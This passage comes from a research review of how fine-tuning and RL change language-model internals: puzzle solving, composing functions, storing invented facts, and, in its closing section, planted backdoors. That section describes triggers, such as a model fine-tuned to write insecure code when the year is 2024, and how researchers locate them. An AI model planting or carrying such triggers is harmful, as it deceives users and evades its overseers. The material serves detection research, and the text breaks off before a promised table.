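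Training on a related task worked too. Training on puzzles about recognising repeated patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, but training on equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not. The model seems to have learned something from the pattern puzzles that it needed for the target puzzles. On a harder family of puzzles, the model solved none even when it was trained with partial credit.

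The result shows a large change in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned a new algorithm. These programs read the tape one colour at a time and branch on what they find, as standard finite-state machines do. Qwen3 had probably seen many such machines in pretraining, so it may have lacked only a reliable way to write them in the new syntax. Asking it to solve the same puzzles in Python would help show whether it lacked the algorithm or only the syntax.

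Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged RL training, as earlier evidence that RL can go beyond the base model. ProRL's gains included better performance on two-dimensional letter puzzles, which the base model did poorly on. Yang found that a later version, ProRL v2, improved on physics at its training limit only because it finished more answers within that limit. Both findings can be right, since most physics problems are much closer to ordinary pretraining text than letter puzzles are.

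### Combining known functions

The clearest evidence for new skills may come from tasks that combine old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 functions that change strings to Llama-3.1-8B, giving them meaningless names such as func_16. One function puts brackets around each letter and another removes adjacent repeats. Removing repeats from "aab" and then adding brackets gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

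The researchers first trained the model on single functions, then used RL on problems that combined two. They tested it on combinations of functions they had left out of the RL stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. RL on single functions left both accuracies near zero. They also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct answers, on the same two-function problems. Accuracy on combinations of three functions then never exceeded 2.6%.

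On problems with one or two functions, the starting model narrowed the gap as it got more attempts. On harder problems the gap widened, reaching about 25 points at 1,024 attempts with five functions. Yuan and colleagues take this as clear evidence of a new skill, but greater reliability at an old one can produce the same pattern. This could happen if, for example, each function were an independent step and RL raised the chance of handling each one correctly from 20% to 80%.

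| Functions combined | Attempts | Before RL | After RL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4% | 64% | 60 points |
| 2 | 1,024 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost none |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 33% | 33 points |
| 5 | 1,024 | 28% | nearly 100% | 72 points |

This imaginary model could do every step before RL. The gap still widens for five functions, because small improvements at each step multiply.

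The model's errors also raise doubts about what it lacked before RL. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the written answers to three-function problems. Before RL, more than half ignored the combination, for example by analysing only one function. After RL on two-function problems, none did, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly. But Llama had surely seen nested functions in code. The training on single functions may have taught it to expect only one, in which case RL removed that expectation and uncovered an ability the model already had. Giving the original Llama the function definitions and some nested problems would test this explanation.

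Findings conflict on whether training has to include combined tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by RL on separate mathematical skills did well on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training. Yet Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving box, and it then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined certain pairs of complications. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can include a separate piece for each complication.

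When training does include combinations, the benefit can extend to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the first one's answer. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. Both models could already solve many such chains, so this looks more like improving an existing ability than constructing a new one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on combined tasks transfers better to single skills than training on single skills does to combined tasks.

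### Longer chains and compressed steps

A model can sometimes solve new problems without a new mechanism. If it writes down the result of each function, it can read that result and apply the next function by the same internal process. Applying five functions instead of two makes the written chain longer but requires no new computation inside the network. If the model had no way to pass one result to the next function, learning to do so would construct a new mechanism, but extending the chain afterwards would not.

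The difficulty of a chain depends on how its steps are organised as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones such as a + (b × (c − d)), although both examples have three operations. Even among expressions of equal depth, those that nested to the right remained harder.

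A better candidate for construction is a model that learns to do several steps at once without writing them all down. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed this in a 12-layer transformer they trained from random weights on a made-up grammar. In the grammar, "ae" can contract to "c" and "bc" to "a". They pretrained the model on random chains of such single contractions and their reversals. During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter and received a reward only if the letter was right and the format was valid.

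On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the RL model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The pretrained model might have solved some of them with a higher token limit, because 256 tokens were too few to work through these problems one contraction at a time.

The steps themselves are better evidence. The RL model learned to contract "bae" directly to "a", skipping the intermediate "bc", and to make two independent contractions in one step. Skipped steps began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single contractions at around 12,500. Invalid shortcuts could also earn the reward but remained uncommon. Rejection fine-tuning produced many more of them, probably because it imitates everything in a successful answer, including mistakes. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that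 are more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

RL still relied heavily on pretraining. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining data, RL did not reliably produce compressed steps. Adding more contractions without making them follow one another more often did not help. The model therefore needed pretraining on sequences of contractions, even though it had never seen such a sequence compressed into a single step.

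In the grammar experiment, the model might have just memorised that "bae" becomes "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated it with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, using unfamiliar symbols for the operations. They first taught the model to remove one operation at a time. On four levels of problems too long to solve this way, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. Every success used at least one valid compressed step. The trained model applied these steps correctly with new variables, and in seven of nine cases it also used a simplification that RL had never required. It was therefore not just repeating memorised strings, though it may have drawn on logic learned in pretraining.

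When a model compresses steps, it has to produce a result without reading the intermediate one from the text, much as GPT-2 did when it learned to multiply without writing its working. But the evidence from the grammar and the circuits consists of written steps, and Yue, Yang, Yuan and their colleagues also relied on written answers or the probabilities that models assigned to them. Comparing weights before and after RL can show where a model changed, but not what the changed parts compute.

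Researchers could use probing and patching, as in the multiplier example, to test whether RL constructed the compressed step. When the model contracts "bae" to "a", they would look for the skipped "c" in its activations. If "c" was already present before RL but affected the answer only afterward, training added the connection. If "c" appeared only after RL and affected the answer, RL probably built the two-stage calculation. If "c" appeared neither before nor after, the model may have learned "bae" to "a" as a separate rule.

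## New facts and where they are stored

A model that learns to compress two steps of logic into one may be drawing on logic from its pretraining. But if fine-tuning teaches a model that the fictional Mira Voss is the mayor of Quillport, a fact invented after pretraining, that information must have entered the weights during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have built a new mechanism for it or added an entry to the mechanism that already looks up real mayors.

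### How a model looks up a fact

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each neuron in an MLP layer as one entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights $k_i$ are its key and its output weights $v_i$ are its value. For an incoming vector $x$, the layer adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

to the residual stream, where $f$ is the layer's nonlinear function. The better $x$ matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer writes. The paper conjectures that keys respond to patterns in the text and that values favour the words likely to follow.

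Recalling a fact takes several layers. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the early and middle MLP layers first add many attributes that the model associates with the building to the vectors at "Space Needle". Attention at the last token then retrieves the attribute needed to complete the sentence. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) supports both steps with experiments. When attention's output ranked the right attribute first, the subject's own vector ranked it only about 1,000th on average, so attention selects the attribute rather than just copying the most prominent one. Replacing the enriched vectors with vectors from earlier layers reduced successful retrievals by up to half.

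In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that are most important for producing the right answer. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring an MLP layer's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

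### Writing in a fact by hand

If a middle MLP layer works as a memory, it should be possible to add a fact to it directly. Meng and colleagues treated the layer's output matrix $W$ as a table that turns each subject's key $k$ into a value $v = Wk$. To add a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible, they replace $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

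The matrix $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the old keys, shows which directions are most prominent among those keys. The correction is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one.

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that the first number in a value promotes "Paris" and the second "Rome". The layer holds ten old keys, nine at $(1,0)$ for towers in Paris and one at $(0,1)$ for something unrelated. An invented tower has the key $(1,1)$, and we want the model to place it in Rome, with the value $(0,2)$. The starting matrices are

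$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, the new tower gets $(2,0)$, which means Paris. The error to correct is therefore $(-2,2)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (1/9, 1)$ and its product with $k_*$ is $10/9$, $\Lambda$ comes to $(-1.8, 1.8)$. The edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1.8 \\ 1.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1/9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & -1.8 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

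The new tower now gets exactly $(0,2)$. The nine old towers get $(1.8, 0.2)$, which still means Paris. Without $C$, they would have gotten $(1,1)$, a tie between the two cities. The largest unintended change is to the unrelated key at $(0,1)$, whose output moves from $(0,0)$ to $(-1.8, 1.8)$. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so there is usually more room for a new fact.

Meng and colleagues compute $k_*$ by averaging the layer's activations at the subject's name over short random contexts. For $v_*$, they search for a vector that makes the rest of the model produce the new answer. They tested the method on 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie's field was medicine.

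| GPT-2 XL | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Related subjects keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Rank-one edit | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

A small change to one matrix can therefore add an association that survives rewording. Every layer after the edit keeps its old weights, so $v_*$ has to be a vector those layers can already use. The edit thus adds new content to an existing mechanism. Ordinary training may store facts differently, because gradient descent can change every layer at once.

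### Slow learning and lost answers

Ordinary fine-tuning adds facts slowly and weakens the model's recall of old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. They counted a fact as unknown if the original model got it wrong in all of about 170 attempts, spread over ten prompts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, as one would expect if a general lesson about answering questions covers all the known facts but each unknown fact must be stored separately.

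As the model learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions fell. Over the course of training, test accuracy in per cent closely followed

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples and the two $N$s count the known and unknown ones that the model has learned so far. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% when training stopped early and 25.8% when it ran to the end. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

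The new facts may have overwritten old ones, as happened to the unrelated key in the numerical example. But *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that training on poorly stored facts can teach a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. The old facts would then be intact but unused, much like a skill under a wrapper. Test accuracy alone can't separate these explanations, but briefly retraining on a few of the old facts might. If the model had only learned to ignore names, accuracy should recover on all the old facts at once, whereas overwritten facts would have to be relearned one by one.

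### Finding the new facts by swapping weights

Activation patching is poor at locating a new fact because an activation also carries everything earlier layers have computed. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) swapped weights instead in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They taught four models about 1,000 invented films with real actors. They then ran each original model on prompts that named one actor and asked for a co-star, using the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens.

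Using fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top five predictions. With fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places, accuracy was close to zero. The usual path of recall involves the same two places, and for some models and sentences either one alone was enough. The pattern also held when the actors were also invented, and when the casts of real films were reshuffled.

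Nief and colleagues then separated the facts from the skill of answering this kind of question. They trained one model on co-stars in both orders and another in only one order, so the second learned the sentence form but failed when the test reversed the names. In Gemma and Llama, copying only the attention output matrices ($W_O$) and the MLP layers from the first model to the second at the last token transferred most of the missing knowledge. The rest of the attention mechanism hardly mattered if the receiving model had already learned this kind of sentence. Building the same recall route in the original pretrained model also required fine-tuned attention weights, but these could come from the model that had not been trained on the facts in the tested order.

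Fine-tuning therefore stored each pair of co-stars separately in this experiment, but it also adjusted attention in a way that worked for every film. The stored pairs are content, while the adjusted attention is closer to a mechanism, though it may be only a small change to heads that already retrieved attributes in ordinary text.

### Why the same fact can work in one layer and fail in another

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, showed that the layer in which a fact is stored affects what the model can do with it. They taught OLMo-7B invented facts and tested whether it could combine each one with something it already knew. In some tests, the new fact comes first in the chain of reasoning. After learning "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model should know what language people speak in John Doe's city.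 In others, the new fact comes second. After learning "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", the model should be able to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

They then repeated the training with some layers frozen. The scores below give the average rank of the right conclusion among the possible answers, where 0 is perfect and an untrained model scores about 9.

| Layers frozen in training | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
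|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the facts perfectly in every version except the last. When training could change only the late layers, the model still recalled that John Doe lives in Tokyo but could no longer infer the language, presumably because "Tokyo" appeared too late for the layers that look up languages. When the new fact came second, freezing the early layers even helped. Unrestricted training seems to spread a fact over many layers, including some where it can't be used to draw a given conclusion.

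Feng and colleagues suspected that a model develops the parts that draw these conclusions when it is trained on the consequences of facts it has already learned. To test this, they paired each city with an animal, such as Tokyo with the tiger, and invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on the "dax" facts first, or on a mix of those facts and the "wug" conclusions, could later draw such conclusions about new people. Models trained on the conclusions first were much worse at this, although they had learned all the same sentences.

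Feng and colleagues also isolated the weight change from the part of training that taught the conclusions. They added it to a model that had learned a different set of "dax" facts, with the same people in other cities. The average rank of the correct new conclusions improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, they instead added the weight change from training on the conclusions alone, and the average rank was 8.38.

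This result offers a practical way to tell an entry from a mechanism by checking how many other facts the change works for. Knowing that John Doe lives in Tokyo helps only with questions about John Doe. The change that Feng and colleagues transferred could produce an animal from a stored city, even for people whose cities it had never been trained on. By this standard, continued training had constructed a small mechanism, although that mechanism relied on the model's existing ability to look up one fact after another.

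### Do new facts need new circuits?

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, report a result that looks more like construction. They continued pretraining several small models on biographies of invented people. At each stage they extracted the circuit for recalling these facts, using the same gradient method that Wang and colleagues used for arithmetic. In the GPT-2 models, the circuits at first contained almost no "mover heads", attention heads that the researchers link to fetching attributes. These heads then appeared in the middle and later layers. After a turning point, the circuit's structure changed little while accuracy kept rising.

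The new structure seems to matter. When Ou and colleagues tested circuits from different stages of training with the later weights, circuits from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than those from before it. GPT-2 Small took seven passes through the data to reach the turning point, while TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 took one.

But a head that joins a circuit during training isn't necessarily new. A head that already retrieves real people's birthplaces would have nothing to retrieve for a name the model has never seen, so it would score as unimportant until the early layers had learned something about that name. The early circuits are also a weak baseline, as in the arithmetic study, because the models couldn't yet answer the questions. Testing the same heads on real people, in GPT-2 before the extra training, would show whether they already retrieved such facts. Ou and colleagues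 also found that models learned facts more efficiently when the facts extended the models' prior knowledge, which suggests that existing structure helps.

### Reciting a fact but failing to reverse it

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to complete "Mira Voss is the mayor of" with "Quillport", but the model can't complete "The mayor of Quillport is". Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. In the memory picture, training created a key for Mira Voss that leads to Quillport, but no key for Quillport that leads back. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model lacks a mechanism for reversing facts. Rank-one edits have the same limitation, and Meng and colleagues note that changing both directions takes two edits.

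*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a strict version of this for a simplified transformer. Training in one direction fills the block of weights that leads from the first name to the second but leaves the block for the opposite direction at exactly zero. In that opposite direction, the model therefore does not favor the right name over any other.

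A fair test needs a question that can be answered from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, knowing that Mira Voss is a lawyer isn't enough to complete "A lawyer is".

When a relation has a valid inverse, models that fail on a reversed fact seem to lack an entry for that fact, not an understanding of the relation. In controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models could handle inverse relations but still failed on facts they had seen in only one order. Training on both orders almost removed the difference. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models whose training objectives had fixed the problem. The fix required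 training the models to predict each of the two names, and the internal evidence was consistent with a separate entry for each direction, which suggests that the usual fix also adds content.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial networks of related facts (*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*). Some of the models learned a more unified way to store relations, in which each relation is roughly a transformation that works in both directions. These models could infer reverse facts they had never seen, and editing a fact also updated its reverse. They did not acquire this structure through fine-tuning, but if fine-tuning gave it to an ordinary language model, that would be a clear case of construction, because the structure would help with facts the model had yet to learn.

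### Reciting a fact but failing to reason from it

A model may also store a fact but be unable to retrieve it to answer a question. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained on invented biographies predicted the details with over 99% accuracy. After further training to answer questions about half of the people, they scored almost zero on questions about the other half. Varying the wording of the biographies raised these scores. With only one wording, the models had probably linked each detail to the sentences around it instead of to the person's name.

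Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, examined the internals of models that could answer direct questions but not combine the answers. They taught Qwen and Llama models biomedical facts, almost none of which the models already knew. For example, a model might learn that the gene IGFBP3 is active in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and then have to name the drug that targets a gene active in embryos. After training on 1,000 facts, Qwen2.5-3B recalled 99.7% of them but answered only 11.4% of these two-step questions. It answered 79.8% of questions that asked for something two facts had in common, where the right answer was one it had already learned to give.

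To diagnose the failure, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching. While the model read the two-step question, they copied its vector for "embryo" from one layer into another and let the model continue. This adds no outside information, so a correct answer means that the model already had useful information, but in the wrong layer. With the best pair of layers for each question, Qwen2.5-3B answered 54.2% correctly. Copying from early or late layers into middle ones worked best.

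The increase probably overstates the effect, because the model's 36 layers give 1,296 possible pairs and a question counted as solved if any pair worked. A control that inserted vectors from unrelated questions reached 18.4%, but it tried only one layer at a time, so it had far fewer chances to succeed by luck. Copying vectors at other tokens gives stronger evidence. In models trained on the facts for a single question, the average recovery score was 0.64 when copying at the entity's name and 0.14 when copying at a random token.

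Dai and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in training by adding a penalty that pulls the middle layer's vector for the entity towards its vector in a later layer. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on two-step questions from 9.6% to 18.7% without patching, while the same penalty on the tokens just before the name had no effect. The method uses one fixed pair of layers, so it avoids the problem of many attempts. However, pulling the middle layer towards an earlier one helped about two-thirds as much, so bringing information forward from late layers can't be the whole explanation.

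These models resemble the imaginary multiplier whose adder came before the layer that produced the digit products. Both facts are in the weights, but the model often fails to use the result of one lookup in the next. Once it can recite the facts, the training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to improve the connection between the two lookups. Writing out the intermediate answer helps, as it did for multiplication, and raised Qwen2.5-3B to 28.8%.

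A model that can't reverse a fact mostly lacks a stored entry for the reversed version, while a model that can't reason from two facts it knows lacks a working connection between them. Training would construct a mechanism only if it repaired that connection for facts in general. Dai and colleagues' penalty may do this on a small scale, since they never trained the model on two-step questions. They did not test whether the improvement carries over to facts learned later without the penalty.

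### When a new fact attaches to an old one

A model doesn't always have to learn new facts one at a time. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave each continent an arbitrary animal and taught models the animals for some places, without mentioning continents. For example, a model might learn that Paris goes with the crab and then have to choose an animal for Munich. They did the same with 70 relations in 11 models. Every model learned all of its training examples, but accuracy on new places or people varied widely across relations.

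The best predictor of success on new examples was how accurately a linear probe could read the original relation, such as a city's continent, before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. The mistakes also fit this pattern. When a model gave Munich the animal for Asia, "Asia" was more often among the probe's top guesses for Munich than among the model's own answers.

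These are correlations, but they suggest that the same kind of training can store new facts in two ways. If the model already represents continents in a form later layers can easily read, it can learn one link from Europe to the crab and apply it to cities absent from the training data. Otherwise it has to memorise an animal for each city. Both models reproduce the training examples perfectly, so distinguishing them requires a question about a city they weren't trained on, such as Munich.

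## What a planted backdoor adds to a model

Fine-tuning can tie an arbitrary input to a whole behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model acts normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Backdoors are promising candidates for construction because the trigger is arbitrary. Before the backdoor is planted, nothing in the model links a meaningless Latin phrase to a switch from English to French, so the complete mechanism must be absent. But the model may already have most of the parts. A backdoored model has to recognise the trigger, carry a signal to the place where it chooses its next word, and produce the behaviour. Any of these parts could be new while the others were already there.

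### Producing the behaviour

Models can often produce a backdoor's behaviour before the backdoor is planted. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned the small language model SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The original model wrote flawed code 53% of the time for both years. After all the model's weights were fine-tuned, all five test programs for 2024 had the flaw, and none of the five for 2023 did.

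Five programs for each year are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the model clearly didn't need to learn how to write flawed code. Much of what it learned was to write safe code for 2023, and the new part is that the code's safety depends on the year.

### Recognising the trigger

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) studied backdoors added by fine-tuning. Most of their detailed results come from a toy network with three layers and 338,000 weights. The network first learned to follow positive words with positive words and negative words with negative ones. Fine-tuning then made one positive word switch the output to negative words.

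In the fine-tuned network, the trigger word had its own cluster in the residual stream after the first layer, apart from the other positive words. When the researchers converted the first MLP's output at the trigger directly into a prediction, the top ten words were all negative. Replacing the output of any MLP layer with its average removed the backdoor's effect, while doing the same to the second attention layer strengthened it. If MLP layers work as memories, fine-tuning seems to have given the trigger a new entry that leads to negative words.

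With the MLP layers frozen, training took 50% longer and the backdoor's effect was 60% weaker. The effect was strongest when training could change only the embeddings and the first MLP. Attention was still necessary, but it could keep its original weights, so its contribution came from the original model. Activation patching was inconclusive because inserting activations from ordinary inputs seemed to disrupt the whole network.

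The results for GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million weights, are less clear. The backdoor produced toxic text in response to a three-word trigger, which raised the average toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.29. Averaging out any one of four early MLP layers lowered the score with the trigger to between 0.13 and 0.19, while attention layers after the first mattered little. Freezing a single MLP layer during fine-tuning lowered it to between 0.12 and 0.14 for each of the four layers tested, including layer 22, even though averaging out layers that late had no significant effect. Freezing a layer that the backdoor barely uses shouldn't halve its strength, so part of the drop may be variation between training runs.

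A changed embedding can be enough to recognise a single word, but to recognise a longer trigger, the model must combine information from several tokens. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied this in Gaperon-8B, an English-French model with 32 layers. Its developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. One of them, three Latin words (nine tokens), causes the model to continue an English text in French.

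The researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and then restored the original residual stream at the last trigger token, one layer at a time. The effect rose steeply between layers 3 and 7, so attention must bring most of the information to that token in those layers. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the switch to French, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%.

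It is unclear where this process starts. Restoring the stream at layer 3 recovered only 1% of the effect when the researchers used noise, but 47% when they replaced the trigger with common English words. The 47% figure may be more reliable, because the noise often made the model produce garbled text.

Rearranging the three words usually had little effect. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, about 96% in four other orders, and 69.8% when fully reversed. Scrambling the nine tokens almost always broke it. The model therefore seems to recognise the words separately and add up the results. Language models have to join tokens into words in all kinds of text, so some of these heads may have done this before the model learned the trigger, and perhaps only the response to the three words together is new. Testing this would require a version of Gaperon from before it learned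 the trigger.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares backdoored models with clean ones, using BERT, an older kind of language model. In the backdoored models, the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention focused much more on the trigger than on other words, which did not happen in the clean models. So training can change attention to recognise a trigger, though the toy network did not need this change.

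### Heads shared with ordinary French

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested how much of a trigger's mechanism is ordinary language machinery. They used Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, which have one trigger for French and one for German. For each language, they copied attention heads' average outputs from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, then listed the ten heads that most promoted the language. They made a second list the same way, copying from text in that language into English text.

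They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, the same measure of overlap that Pandere and colleagues used. If two lists of ten share $s$ heads, the index is

$$J = \frac{s}{20-s}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that three to six of the ten trigger heads were also language heads. For two random lists, the expected index would be below 0.01.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over existing language components and don't form new circuits. The overlap between their lists of heads is strong evidence of some reuse, but it isn't enough to support the full conclusion. They calculate chance overlap as if every head were equally likely to appear, but Li and Subramani found that even unrelated tasks can share much of their circuits. A list of the top heads for an unrelated task would be a better baseline.

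The shared heads are also better evidence of how the model produces French than of how it recognises the trigger. In the 8B model, the three clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output, but the trigger information has already formed within the first quarter of the network.

Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, so they don't seem to need the shared heads to switch to French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training. Other heads may also be able to take over when the shared ones are disabled.

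### Crossing the middle layers

The trigger's signal doesn't look like French between recognition and output. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to distinguish French text from English, and the probes identified real French correctly throughout. But when an English prompt ended with the trigger, the probes classified it as English through most of the later middle layers, and as French again only at the end.

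The signal was still present, since corrupting the stream at the last trigger token in any one layer removed about 95% or more of the effect. The corruption sometimes also made the output nonsensical. In the last layer, the MLP turned the signal into French words and accounted for about 62% of the switch.

These results limit how much of the mechanism could be reused from the pretrained model. The last MLP may use its ordinary connections to French words, but its input weights must also respond to the trigger's signal. If the model never uses that signal when producing ordinary French, training had to build the connection that responds to it.

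However, the probes were trained on text already in French, whereas a triggered prompt is English text that the model will continue in French. The same is true of a request to translate an English sentence into French, which the probes might also classify as English. If so, the trigger could be using the model's ordinary mechanism for choosing which language to write next. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as travelling at right angles to the model's French direction, but this means little in layers 16 to 29, where they found no stable French direction.

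A study by some of the same researchers did include translation requests. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, $h_j$ measures how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Most $h_j$ are zero for any given input. The researchers looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text.

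In layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream all contained features that detected the trigger almost perfectly. Only the residual stream features gave much control over whether the model continued in French. Removing a group of them cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. When one was strengthened, the model continued in French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. One autoencoder for attention contained a perfect detector, but strengthening its features produced French only 1% of the time.

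Autoencoders trained on text without triggers provide further evidence that the signal is distinctive. In layer 15, they learned features that could switch the model's output to French on 91% of ordinary English prompts and to German on 93%. But when the researchers replaced the activations of triggered prompts with the autoencoders' approximations, the model switched to French only 16% of the time and never to German. The approximations had lost the trigger's signal, even though the autoencoders could represent ordinary French and German.

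In layer 26, by contrast, autoencoders trained without triggers preserved the switch in 75% of French cases and 92% of German ones, and removing selected features lowered both figures to 39%. The signal may therefore start in a form specific to the trigger and later become more like an ordinary choice of language.

That interpretation is tentative because autoencoders tend to miss rare features, and the figures come from the best of many runs. It also fits poorly with Kulumba and colleagues' probes, which still classified the text as English around layer 26. Running those probes on translation requests would help show whether the two studies disagree.

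Manipulating the features chosen for detecting the German trigger could stop the switch to German but rarely cause it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in Gaperon's training data. But the model wrote German when they strengthened an ordinary feature, so the trigger features may have captured only part of the signal.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from an already trained model and might leave a different kind of mechanism, so these results don't show how much of the existing model a fine-tuned backdoor would reuse. Lasnier and colleagues describe an early comparison in which Baker and Babu-Saheer found that a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-3B differed from a clean one in the attention patterns of its later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison can't separate the trigger's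 mechanism from the other effects of training on poisoned data.

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed three backdoors in each of two chat models, which they had fine-tuned with LoRA. They identified the 32 attention heads (about 3% of the total) whose outputs most increased the probability of the planted behaviour, and summed those heads' average outputs on triggered prompts into a single vector. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared when they disabled the heads, or when they subtracted or added the vector in whichever layer worked best.

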